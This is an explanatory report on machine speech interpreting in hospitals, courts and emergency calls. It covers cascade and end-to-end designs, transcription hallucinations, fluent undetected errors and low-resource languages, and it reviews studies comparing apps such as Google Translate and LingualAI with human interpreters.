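# Automatic interpreting in high-stakes settings: human oversight and the choice between a machine and a human interpreter

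## What automatic interpreting is and what a human interpreter does

Automatic interpreting is the live translation of speech by a machine during a conversation or event. Vendors and researchers also call it machine interpreting or AI interpreting. The term excludes the subtitling of recorded video, where nobody is waiting to reply, and the translation of letters and leaflets, which a colleague can check before they go out. It also excludes sign languages, which a machine must capture with a camera and process using different methods.

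An English-speaking doctor at a hospital wants to know what a patient takes for her blood pressure, but the patient speaks only Polish. If the hospital has planned for this, a qualified interpreter joins them in person, by phone or by video. A qualified interpreter is someone whose language skill, training and ethics meet the standard that the setting requires. In United States health care, that standard is a legal one and includes confidentiality, as National Law Review's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* explains. If nobody has planned for it, the patient's son or a Polish-speaking porter may step in as an ad hoc interpreter, an untrained person who interprets because they happen to be there. Or the doctor may use automatic interpreting, through a translation app on a phone.

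Speaking both languages does not make someone a qualified interpreter. In *Behind the Badge*, Marshall interviewed Sylvana Fernandez-Ellauri about her work as an interpreter at the University of Virginia's hospital. Fernandez-Ellauri had learned English as a girl and practised as a paediatrician in Uruguay, but she still had to train and earn a national certification before she could interpret at the hospital.

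### Consecutive and simultaneous interpreting

Human interpreters and machines both work in two modes, consecutive and simultaneous. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker stops and the interpreter then translates everything the speaker has just said. Most medical appointments and most witness testimony use this mode. In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking. At a conference, a human interpreter usually speaks from a soundproof booth into the audience's earphones, and in a courtroom she often whispers to the defendant.

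A simultaneous interpreter has to choose how far to lag behind the speaker. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025), a review of the literature on human interpreters by speech-translation researchers at Apple, cites average lags of two to five seconds. An interpreter who follows more closely has too little context and makes mistakes, while one who waits longer starts to forget, falls behind and has to rush. Software does not tire or forget in that way, but it also has trouble when context is missing. The main verb of a German sentence can come at the end, for example, so a system that starts producing English earlier has to guess. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) notes that, in systems built on large models, waiting longer does not always improve quality proportionately.

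The consecutive mode is mostly easier for a machine, but the software has to detect when a speaker has finished, and it commonly relies on silence to do so. If a patient pauses to remember the name of a drug, the software may start translating halfway through her sentence, whereas a human interpreter would have seen that she was still thinking.

### One sentence through two kinds of system

When the doctor asks about her tablets, the patient answers, "Biorę… chyba dwie tabletki dziennie", roughly "I take… I think two tablets a day". She pauses after the first word, and her voice goes up at the end.

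A cascade system handles this in separate steps. Speech recognition turns the sound into written Polish, often without reliable punctuation. Machine translation turns the Polish text into English text, for example "I probably take two tablets a day". Speech synthesis then reads the English aloud in an even voice. The design is decades old. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces it from JANUS, an early modular system, to later projects that extended it to broadcasts and unrestricted topics.

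Each step works only from the previous step's output. If recognition turns *dwie* (two) into some other number, the translation step renders that number correctly, and the doctor hears a fluent English sentence with the wrong dose in it. If nobody in the conversation notices before acting on it, this is an undetected error. Even when every word comes through, the pause and the rising voice are lost because plain text doesn't record them, so the word "probably" is the only sign of the patient's doubt. Jonathan Downie, an interpreter and researcher who described both designs for *The Linguist* in spring 2024, lists emotion, intonation, accent, speed, volume and emphasis among the things a cascade ignores.

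The written stages let staff display or store the transcript. *Machine Interpreting*, an undated introduction to the field from the University of Mainz, notes that they also let developers add or replace a component without rebuilding the rest.

An end-to-end system uses a single model to turn the patient's spoken Polish directly into spoken English, with no separate written stage. Developers train it on recordings of speech paired with recordings of the same content in the other language. The input includes her pause and rising voice, so in principle the English could sound hesitant too. There are also fewer stages at which errors can accumulate, and the translation may arrive sooner.

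Researchers also use "end-to-end" or "direct" more loosely, for models that translate speech into text and leave the speaking to a separate synthesiser. Much of the published comparison concerns these models, so it is only indirect evidence about speech-to-speech systems. It favours cascades, the older design. Research teams usually test their systems in the regular evaluation campaign of the International Conference on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT). *Hearing to Translate* (2025) reports that cascades again outperformed direct systems in the 2024 and 2025 campaigns, especially cascades that combined a strong speech model with a large language model. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* reports that cascades also dominated the simultaneous entries in the most recent campaign, with only one end-to-end submission among them.

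Using a single model also does not guarantee that tone of voice affects the output. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared language models that accept audio with matched pipelines of speech recognition plus a text model. Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The pipelines did better in background noise. The audio models retained information about how a sentence was spoken but did not use it, and the paper attributes this to their training rather than their architecture. These were not interpreting products, but a hospital considering a product advertised as "end-to-end" should still ask for a test in which the patient sounds unsure.

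### What a human interpreter does besides translating

A qualified interpreter in the same room can use what she sees as well as what she hears, such as the patient frowning at the pill box. She can ask whether "two tablets a day" means two at once or one in the morning and one at night, and she tells the doctor that she is asking so that he knows what she and the patient are discussing. If the patient answers a question the doctor didn't ask, she can say that there seems to be a misunderstanding.

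Fernandez-Ellauri also manages the conversation to some extent. She told Marshall that she opens every appointment with ground rules: everything is confidential, the doctor and patient should speak to each other and not to her, and she will interpret whatever they say, so they should not say anything they do not want interpreted. She said that ten minutes later they have forgotten the rules and are looking at her again.

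Sperber and colleagues sort this kind of work into six goals. They take immediacy, embodiment and agency, which describe how an interpreter works, from the interpreting scholar Franz Pöchhacker. Faithfulness, clarity and ease of comfort, which describe what good interpreting is like for the listener, come from another interpreting scholar, Roderick Jones. The table lists the six goals alongside Sperber and colleagues' assessment of speech translation in August 2025.

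| Goal | What it asks of an interpreter | State of the technology in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Immediacy | Speak at the pace of the conversation, in the place where it happens | The one goal at which machines can meet the standard |
| Embodiment | Use gestures, faces, objects and the room, both to understand and to be understood | First steps with visual input; a screen can make up for some of what a body does |
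| Agency | Choose what to do: ask, explain, switch mode, refuse to continue | Few available actions, such as starting and stopping |
| Faithfulness | Convey what the speaker meant and admit doubt | Methods for estimating uncertainty exist, with little use in speech translation |
| Clarity | Speak in short, well-formed sentences and make implied links explicit | Early work on simplifying sentences, little on implied meaning |
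| Ease of comfort | Sound pleasant, work reliably, spare the listener effort | Few studies |

Agency probably matters most when something goes wrong. Sperber and colleagues, again drawing on Jones, describe what an interpreter does when she is in doubt. If she is unsure of a minor detail, she simplifies or generalises. If the detail is important, she asks the speaker, or admits that she missed it if she cannot ask. When this happens too often, for instance because of bad sound, she warns her listeners or declines to go on until conditions improve. A system without these options produces its best guess in the same voice as everything else. Downie points out that neither a cascade nor an end-to-end system can check whether people have understood the output.

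The six goals need some adjusting for a clinic or a courtroom, because Sperber and colleagues drew mainly on conference interpreting and set dialogue aside. A conference interpreter drops the speaker's false starts, may silently change "million" to "billion" when the context makes the slip obvious, and may soften a rude remark that the speaker plainly regrets. Fernandez-Ellauri follows a stricter rule, adding nothing, leaving nothing out and passing on the tone even when she dislikes it. This makes sense in her setting, where a patient's "I think" prompts the doctor to look at the bottle. An interpreter who said only "two tablets a day" would be clearer but would make the consultation worse by removing that prompt, as would software that developers have tuned to produce clean, confident speech. Sperber and colleagues wonder whether users would want silent corrections from a machine at all.

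The interpreter's role is also limited, most strictly in court. A court interpreter does not advise the defendant, explain the law or help a witness improve an answer. If a witness does not understand the word "bail", the interpreter conveys the question or reports the difficulty, and the judge or a lawyer explains the word. If an answer could mean two things, the interpreter keeps it ambiguous where the other language allows. Otherwise, the interpreter tells the court about the ambiguity and leaves the follow-up question to the lawyers. A chatbot-style system that added a definition of bail would be overstepping this role, even if the definition were accurate. Medical interpreters are often allowed to do slightly more, such as point out that a cultural reference may have been misunderstood, though practice varies between countries and employers.

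Confidentiality is harder to compare. An interpreter has a personal duty to keep what is said confidential, whereas an app's confidentiality depends on where the audio goes, who stores it and what contract, if any, the hospital has signed.

### High-stakes settings

A setting is high-stakes when a misunderstanding can seriously harm someone's health, liberty, legal status or rights. With the blood-pressure tablets, a wrong number leads to a wrong dose. In a criminal court, an interpreting error can turn "I think it was him" into "it was him", which makes a hesitant identification sound firm. In an asylum interview, if the interpreter or the machine gets a date wrong, it may contradict the applicant's written statement, and the official who decides the claim may think the applicant is lying.

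In emergency calls, harm can come within minutes, and a lot can depend on a single word. In 1995 a young girl who was not a native English speaker called 911 in Lowell, Massachusetts, whispering because the gunman was still in her home. The call-taker never made out the word "shooting" and sent police to an injured child. They found the girl shot in the face and her three siblings dead. Ed Davis, then the city's police superintendent, recounts the case in Police1's *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, an article that a vendor of emergency-call software sponsored. The whispering may have mattered as much as the language, and the idea that software would have caught the word is only the vendor's suggestion.

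The stakes depend more on the conversation than on where it takes place. Booking a patient's next appointment at a hospital desk is usually low-stakes, but the conversation becomes high-stakes if she mentions that she has chest pain.

### Systems on offer and how widely people use them

Much of the use so far has been improvised. Vieira (2024), in *Uses of AI Translation in UK Public Service Contexts*, surveyed 2,520 people in health and social care, legal services, emergency services and the police between February and April 2024. A third of them, 829 people, had used machine translation at work. Of those, 467 had used it to talk with someone in person and 164 to talk by phone or in an online meeting (people could tick both). Google Translate was the tool used by 96.1%, and 68% said the decision to use it was typically their own. More than half had used a personal device, and 72% had never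 had workplace training that mentioned such tools.

Those 467 people make up about 18.5% of the whole sample, which is the closest thing to an independent figure for automatic interpreting in high-stakes work. The figure is rough because some of them may have typed a sentence and held up the screen, and because the respondents came from a paid online panel, not a representative sample of the workforce. It also predates the current products.

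By 2026 vendors were selling systems for particular settings. The conference platform KUDO launched one at the start of 2023, and Interprefy followed. *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that Monash Health, a Melbourne health network, was testing a real-time tool from the company Heidi in its hospitals and clinics, at first in 10 languages. 45% of the network's patients speak a language other than English at home.

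Emergency call centres are a newer market for automatic interpreting, and the attraction is clear. Vieira's *Critical Language Barriers* quotes a call-handling supervisor who described struggling even to tell a 999 caller with no English that an interpreter was about to join the line. 911Translate (2026) offers American centres a free service in more than 70 languages that connects in under a second, and claims that telephone interpreters routinely take two to ten minutes. Two months later, Convey911's *ConveyConnect Launches AI Interpreter Built for 911 and Emergency Communications* (2026) announced the "first" such product built for 911, which covers 26 languages and has a button that brings in a human interpreter. Both sources are press releases and should be read with caution, since Convey911 claimed to be first after 911Translate had already announced its service. The Convey911 release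 also says that human interpreters remain the default for high-stakes calls, which is a large exception because many emergency calls are high-stakes.

It is harder to say how many organisations have bought such systems. Boostlingo's *New Report Finds That Interpreting Technology Can Make Language Access More Reliable* (2026) gives the most direct figures: of more than 370 buyers and providers of interpreting, 16.8% said they used automatic interpreting and another 15.9% were evaluating it. Boostlingo sells both automatic and human interpreting, so it has an interest in the result. A survey of people who arrange interpreting for a living would also tend to miss informal use, such as a nurse using Google Translate on her own phone. Half of the respondents reported cases in which someone needed an interpreter and did not get one.

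## How automatic interpreting goes wrong

A cascade system can go wrong when it captures the sound, recognises the words, translates them or reads the translation aloud. An early mistake usually reaches the listener, as the misheard number of tablets did.

### From the microphone to the loudspeaker

Background noise, such as a trolley in the corridor, can disrupt automatic interpreting in a clinic, and so can a patient's pauses. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) report tests from October 2023 of six commercial speech recognisers on interviews with American English speakers, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that follows brain damage and often makes people pause. Microsoft Azure's default model stopped transcribing during the long pauses, so the team had to use a different one. If a Polish patient said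 that she had no allergies, paused, and then added "apart from penicillin", a system that cut her off at the pause would send the translation step a sentence that was complete and grammatical but dangerously wrong.

Speech recognition tends to confuse similar sounds. *PiDA* (2026), a study of Vietnamese speech translation, found that systematic confusions of this kind caused most of the wrong words. An error can therefore be a real word that looks unremarkable in the transcript. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) found that one wrong character can change the question a speaker asked. Translation often makes these errors worse because developers train the translation model on clean text, as *PiDA* points out, and it copes badly with a faulty transcript.

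Translation can fail even when every word in the transcript is right, partly because speech has no punctuation. A doctor says, "Don't drive. If you feel dizzy, call us." If the software puts the break in the wrong place, the patient hears, "Don't drive if you feel dizzy. Call us", and concludes that she may drive when she feels fine. In *Towards Red Teaming in Multimodal and Multilingual Translation*, Ropers, Dale and colleagues (2024) attribute some reversals of meaning in safety instructions to unclear sentence boundaries. They asked bilingual employees of Meta to provoke serious errors in two of the company's speech translation models, mostly between English and languages such as Arabic, Hindi and Spanish. With the first model, SeamlessM4T v2, 11 of 438 written translations had the opposite meaning or emotion, and 14 had wrong numbers or units. These rates don't represent everyday use,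 because the testers were trying to cause errors. Ropers and colleagues still recommend warning users against using the model to translate safety instructions or legal language.

A synthetic voice can add errors. From the same 1,168 inputs, the second model, SeamlessExpressive, made 33 errors in numbers, units or dates in its written output and 41 in its spoken output. Ropers and colleagues think the voice probably pronounced some numbers unintelligibly. A patient who hears the wrong dose may answer, "Yes, I understand", and the system will translate that correctly, so the clinician may not learn of the error.

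### Text that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes produce text that matches nothing in the audio, which researchers call hallucination. In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short recordings of English speech through OpenAI's recogniser, Whisper, two times each (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). They looked for differences between the two transcripts, because invented text tended to change between runs while correctly recognised words stayed the same. After checking by hand, they found invented phrases or sentences in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. The true figure is probably higher, since the method misses invented text that was identical in both runs.

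One speaker described a serious "strain of viral something", and Whisper added to the transcript that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics". Of the affected transcripts, 38% contained something the team judged harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or relationship, or a link to a website. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts", and that hospitals were using it anyway to transcribe doctors' appointments.

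Whisper was more likely to invent text when a recording contained silence. It did so in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia, who pause more, and 1.2% of recordings of people without it. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that the model relies too heavily on patterns in language when the audio contains little information. That would fit the "Thank you for watching!" that Whisper added after someone retelling *Cinderella* trailed off. The researchers expect very elderly people and non-native speakers to be at risk too, but did not test this. A patient in pain or a frightened caller may well pause as often as someone with aphasia.

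In December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced invented text, seemingly because of an update. The team ran the same recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI, found no invented text, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI.

That conclusion is out of date. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) tested seven speech recognisers that did well on a public leaderboard in June 2025, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. All seven invented text when transcribing English-language calls between companies and their investors. They did so in 21% to 44% of recordings, but the team deliberately picked recordings on which the models disagreed, so these rates don't show how often it happens in everyday use. Many of the inventions were short, such as "thank you", "okay" and "yes". Even among the models that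 mostly added harmless filler, more than a quarter of the inventions severely distorted the meaning, according to the language model that rated them. An invented "yes" may do little damage on an investors' call, but in a clinic it could be taken as a patient's consent to an operation.

Recordings without any speech give a cleaner test, because the right transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such recordings. Three newer recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and Funasr-ASR, did better but still wrote text for 25% to 29% of noise recordings in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper about recognising whispered speech. The paper's own model did so for 4.5%, which suggests that training can remove much of the problem. Whisper's faults may also persist in other recognisers.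 *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that other developers have trained recognisers, including Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper, on transcripts that Whisper produced.

A cascade's translation step has only the transcript, so it translates the invented sentences along with the real ones.

### How small failure rates add up

Suppose that recognition, translation and speech output each fail on 2% of utterances, and that a failure at one stage has no bearing on failures at the others. The figures are illustrative and the independence is an assumption. An utterance comes through intact only if all three stages succeed:

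0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.941

About 5.9% of utterances suffer at least one failure. The chance that a 40-utterance conversation has none is 0.941⁴⁰, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one is about 91%. On average, slightly more than two utterances in such a conversation are affected.

In practice, failures cluster in certain appointments, such as those held in noisy rooms, while others may have none, and this would bring the 91% down. Many failures are also harmless, like a missing "well" at the start of a sentence. Even so, a hospital that reads "98% accurate" in a brochure needs to know whether the vendor is counting words, utterances or conversations, and at which stage.

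An end-to-end system has no separate transcript to pass errors along, so the risk of failure no longer compounds across stages, but it still compounds across utterances. A single model that fails on 2% of utterances has a 55% chance of at least one failure in 40, and one that fails on 5.9% is back at 91%. The risk therefore depends on the model's failure rate, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Hearing to Translate* compared six language models that accept speech with 16 other systems across 13 language pairs. Cascades were the most reliable overall, though the newest speech models matched or beat them in some settings. Jung and Choi found that a model with direct access to the audio beat a comparable cascade on noisy Korean speech, but the task was answering questions rather than translating, and *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* found the opposite in noise.

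Models that take in sound directly also invent text. Ropers and colleagues asked SeamlessM4T v2 to translate recordings of noise and music. Of the 30 English outputs they checked, 25 were invented and five correctly described a noise or music. In French, Russian and Spanish, however, most outputs were correct descriptions. *HalluAudio* (2026) asked several models what the speaker was saying in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview produced a sentence about rising tuition costs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash answered, "She asked if I had seen the movie."

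### Errors that listeners notice and errors that sound right

Fantinuoli and Prandi (2021), in *Towards the evaluation of automatic simultaneous speech translation from a communicative perspective*, compared Azure's live English-to-Italian translation with the work of conference interpreters on five extracts of about two minutes each. One speaker mentioned nine billion dollars raised through ICOs, which are sales of new cryptocurrencies. In the machine's Italian, the money had come through "i devoti ghiacciati", roughly "the frozen devotees", and any Italian listener would know that something had gone wrong. The speech recogniser had evidently mistranscribed "ICOs", and the system then translated the faulty transcript.

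In the same small study, a human interpreter made a very different error. A speaker said that there were many historical examples of people overestimating how fast something would take effect. The interpreter said "underestimating" in Italian, while the machine translated the passage correctly. Raters who judged the clarity of the Italian without seeing the English gave the interpreter's version a median of five on a six-point scale.

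Both machines and human interpreters make fluent errors, which are more dangerous than obvious nonsense and account for most undetected errors. A doctor who hears about "frozen devotees" asks again, which takes half a minute and causes some embarrassment. But if he hears a well-formed sentence that means the opposite of what the patient said, he acts on it.

In *Embracing AI in Regulated Industries Without Compromising Meaningful Access*, Foley quotes Cristina Llop, a legal expert who reviewed live machine-assisted translations at legal aid centres. Staff thought they had the client's full story, but the translation had missed a detail like "I never received the notice", so their advice was off target. Llop calls these "parallel conversations", in which both sides leave satisfied but have understood different things. Foley, who works for a language-services company, gives no count, so the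 account shows that this happens but not how often.

A more fluent system can leave more errors undetected even if it makes fewer errors overall. Suppose an old system makes ten errors in a long conversation, and people notice seven because they are nonsensical, leaving three undetected. Its successor makes only five errors, but its language is so smooth that people notice just one, leaving four undetected. A real upgrade might well reduce both noticed and unnoticed errors. But a listener who doesn't speak the other language cannot compare the output with the original, and has to judge it by how it sounds and whether it is plausible. A doctor will query a mistranslated dose of twenty tablets a day, but probably not one of three.

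Software also has trouble detecting invented text in transcripts. Barański and colleagues tested whether they could find it using perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. This worked barely better than guessing, because the invented text was often as fluent and concise as correct transcripts. More elaborate warning tools exist, but they have their own weaknesses.

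### Tone, politeness and silent guesses

A system can choose a valid translation of a word and still get the speaker's meaning wrong. The Polish word *ręka* can mean either hand or arm. If the patient with high blood pressure says "boli mnie ręka", she may mean that her arm hurts, which a doctor might connect with her heart, but the system has to pick one meaning and may output "hand". Persian has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a system translating an asylum interview into English may choose a gender for the applicant's partner without marking it as a guess. If the claim rests on the applicant's sexuality, a wrong choice could make the whole account look false. Models also get gender wrong when the sentence makes it clear. In the Meta tests, gender errors ranked second or fourth among the serious errors, depending on the languages involved.

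Politeness creates a similar problem in the other direction. English has one "you", while Polish has a familiar *ty* and a polite *pan* or *pani*. A system that picks the familiar form makes the doctor sound as if he were talking to a child, and he may not know why the patient has become curt. Tone can be lost too. "Why did you stop taking them?" may express concern or reproach depending on how the doctor says it, and a flat synthetic voice can make concern sound like reproach.

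A qualified interpreter who is unsure asks for clarification. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, argues that current systems usually produce the most probable output, however serious a mistake would be, and give listeners no sign of doubt. He regards this as a safety problem in medical and legal settings. One remedy he sketches, as a proof of concept, is to instruct a language model to add a hedge such as "approximately" or leave words out when its confidence is low. This could backfire in a clinic, because a doctor who hears "approximately two tablets" cannot tell whether the hedge came from the patient or the software, and won't know to ask about words the software left out. It would be clumsier but safer for the software to request that the speaker repeat the sentence.

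### Languages with little training data

Every stage learns from examples. A recogniser needs recordings with transcripts, a translation model needs texts in both languages, and an end-to-end system needs speech paired with its translation, which is the scarcest of the three. *End-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition and Speech Translation* (2025) describes the shortage of this paired speech as a bigger problem than that of translated text, particularly for languages with few resources. Where examples are lacking, the model still produces output, using patterns it learned from other data.

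*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined how large language models translated written text into English from several languages, including Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. For these two, in many cases the models invented the output for an entire subject area. Some of it was random, and some had religious themes, perhaps because scripture makes up much of the available text. The most worrying outputs were on topic but unrelated to the source sentence. A nurse who asked about a fever could get a sensible English sentence about health that the patient had never said.

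A language's similarity to a widely spoken one helps automatic translation only partly. Sylheti, which many British Bangladeshis speak, is closely related to Bangla. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), human annotators checked five language models' translations of 200 sentences in each direction between the two. With ordinary prompts, typically 15% to 17% of the outputs contained invented or inconsistent content. A prompt that included information about the dialect reduced this to between 12.6% and 13.8%. These tests used written text, so they don't include any speech recognition errors that would occur in live interpreting.

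Evidence is scarce for these languages as well. *Hearing to Translate* paired English with German, Dutch, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese, because those were the languages most of its systems supported. A hospital can find good published tests for German, and probably an interpreter too, but it may find neither for Dinka.

### The accuracy illusion

Fantinuoli uses the term "accuracy illusion" for the gap between how well systems score on tests and how well they work in use. He argues that some systems approach human level on tests of textual fidelity, yet users find them far worse than a professional interpreter. He describes a business meeting in which the machine's translation is textually accurate, with all the names and figures right. But the machine lags two turns behind, doesn't make clear what "this proposal" refers to, and weakens the cues that tell people whether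 a decision is final. The participants interrupt each other, backtrack and eventually switch to English.

He gives two reasons. Developers tune their systems to measures such as word error rate, the share of words a speech recogniser gets wrong, and BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. They also treat interpreting as turning one text into another, when much of the work is timing, taking turns and repairing misunderstandings.

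The criticism of the measures is justified, because they can miss serious errors. Mei and colleagues point out that if someone says "the metrics", the transcripts "metrics" and "the mets" have the same word error rate, though only the first keeps the meaning. In *HALAS*, invented text appeared in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%, or one word in sixteen, which would count as a good result in a test average.

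The claim about users has less support. Fantinuoli's is a position paper with no new data, and the business meeting is an illustration rather than a case he observed. He cites two 2026 studies, by Korybski and colleagues and by Matsushita, as evidence that users are dissatisfied, but does not describe who the users were or which systems they tried. Researchers have also begun to move beyond the measures he criticizes. *Hearing to Translate* uses newer automatic measures and includes hesitant, emotional and noisy speech, but it still scores the translations and not whether two people understood each other.

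Fantinuoli lists what a system would need to match a human interpreter, but he notes that a system with only some of these abilities might still be useful, depending on the setting. Testing this would mean giving people a real task, such as agreeing on a dose, and checking whether they could complete it using the machine. He acknowledges that such tests are costly and hard to standardise.

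## How automatic interpreting compares with human interpreters

Two studies from 2026 each compared a machine with trained interpreters on the same medical speech. In one, Google Translate made seven times as many clinically significant errors as the interpreters. In the other, a system built for hospitals came close to certified interpreters on terminology and meaning, though it sounded much worse. Both findings can be true because the studies used different systems, kinds of speech and measures.

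### Serious errors in what doctors tell patients

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient appointments. The passages averaged 78.5 words and kept every "um" and unfinished sentence. In one, a doctor explains the signs of low blood sugar. In another, a doctor tells a patient when the dose of a blood-pressure drug would have to go up.

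In early 2026 an investigator read each of the 14 passages aloud into Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. For each language, an interpreter interpreted the same passages from the original recordings, so the app and the interpreters each produced 84 translations. The interpreters worked in the local community and had completed a four-week course in medical interpreting, but none was certified by the national board.

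Professional translators who had not seen the English then translated everything back into English. Two researchers compared the results with the doctors' words. A clinician with 25 years' experience, who did not know the language or whether a passage came from the app, decided which errors mattered for care. The clinician considered it harmless to replace "cyst" with "swelling". But one instruction changed from "every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "if you don't have a headache every morning", which could confuse a patient about when to take a drug.

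The table shows how many of the 14 passages in each language contained errors.

| Language | App: wording wrong | App: clinically significant | Interpreter: wording wrong | Interpreter: clinically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 6 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Arabic | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Burmese | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Swahili | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
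| All (of 84) | 28 | 28 | 17 | 4 |

The app made clinically significant errors in 33.3% of its passages, and the interpreters made them in 4.8% of theirs. That is about one faulty passage for every 235 words the app translated and one for every 1,650 words the interpreters translated.

The app made clinically significant errors in 42.9% of passages in the four less common languages, compared with 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese. The odds of such an error were about four times as high, but the confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 12.8, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

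The Amharic interpreter did about as badly as the app. The interpreter got the wording wrong in more passages than the app did, and made three serious errors to the app's four. That one person made three of the four serious human errors in the study. Without Amharic, the interpreters' rate of serious errors falls to one in 70, while the app's stays at about a third. Feinberg and colleagues mention several possible causes, including a limited local workforce and faults in the back-translation, and warn against judging all interpreters of a language by one.

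The comparison was not quite even. The app processed an investigator's reading, while the interpreters worked from recordings of the doctors. A clear reading probably helped the app, though an "um" read off a page may sound odd enough to cause errors. Some passages also ran to 140 words, whereas a doctor using a phone would tend to stop after a sentence or two. The interpreters were at a disadvantage too, since they could not ask the doctors what they meant.

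The two researchers who did the scoring also couldn't tell an error in the back-translation from an error by the app or the interpreter. They agreed well on a sample of 20 passages, but after that one scored only the app and the other only the interpreter. If the one who scored the app was stricter, the app would look worse than it was. The clinician's blind review reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the clinician saw only the passages that the researchers had already marked as wrong.

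That makes the Burmese and Swahili rows puzzling, since they show a higher number of clinically significant errors by the app than of errors in wording. The wording column may count only passages marked "totally wrong", not those marked "partially wrong". Feinberg and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

The abstract and the results section also give different test statistics, and simple arithmetic shows which to trust. The researchers used McNemar's test for paired data, which looks only at passages where one side erred and the other did not. If *b* is the number of passages that only the app got wrong, and *c* the number that only the interpreter got wrong, then in its basic form

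χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The app made 28 clinically significant errors and the interpreters four, so b − c, the number of passages only the app got wrong minus the number only the interpreter got wrong, must be 24. The statistic is largest when c is zero, at 24² / 24 = 24, so the abstract's 45.07 is impossible, whereas the 24.00 in the results section fits. For wording, b − c is 28 − 17 = 11, which gives a maximum of 11 and rules out the abstract's 19.78. The 7.12 in the results section fits if the app alone got 14 passages wrong and the interpreter alone got three wrong. Both plausible figures are still statistically significant. However, the tests treat the 84 passages as independent, when they are the same 14 passages in six languages.

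Somewhat stricter judgment by a researcher is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference, so it is reasonable to conclude that these interpreters made far fewer serious errors than this app did on this material. The 33.3% figure is much less certain, and it can't be taken as the error rate of automatic interpreting in general.

### What it takes to match an interpreter

*Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a machine's translation was close enough to a certified interpreter's. UTHealth Houston, a university health centre in Texas, both developed LingualAI, a cascade system, and ran the test. That is a reason for caution, although the researchers set their pass mark in advance and reported where the system fell short.

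The study used scripts for three ear, nose and throat appointments, with 33 lines in all. English speakers recorded the clinicians' lines and Spanish speakers recorded the patients' lines. LingualAI and two certified interpreters translated the recordings. Nine bilingual clinicians then rated the translated audio on 12 qualities, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Nobody told them which versions came from the machine, but a synthetic voice is easy to recognise.

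An ordinary significance test looks for any difference between two groups. If it finds none, the groups may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. To deal with this ambiguity, researchers running a non-inferiority test decide beforehand how much worse the new method may be, and the method passes only if the data rule out a larger deficit.

Singh and colleagues set this margin at 0.30 points. For each quality, they subtracted the machine's average rating from the interpreters' and calculated an upper bound for the gap, using a one-sided 95% confidence interval. The machine passed if the upper bound was below the margin. For terminology, the gap was 0.07 and the upper bound was 0.18, so it passed. For grammar, the gap was 0.21 but the upper bound was 0.34, so it failed. The grammar result means the data could not rule out a gap larger than 0.30, but it does not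 prove that the machine's grammar was unacceptably worse.

| Quality | Gap (interpreter minus machine) | Upper bound | Within 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Adequacy of meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
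| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
| Prosody (rhythm and intonation) | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Confidence in clinical use | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

The system passed on three of 12 qualities, including the two closest to accuracy. It passed all of its main tests only if clarity is not counted among them, and the paper is inconsistent on this point. The results section lists clarity as a third primary measure, while the methods section puts it among the voice-related ones.

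The results depend heavily on the choice of margin. Singh and colleagues based theirs partly on earlier studies and partly on bilingual clinicians' view that a drop of 0.30 would start to affect their confidence in a translation. When the researchers tried a margin of 0.20 on the first two scripts, only terminology passed.

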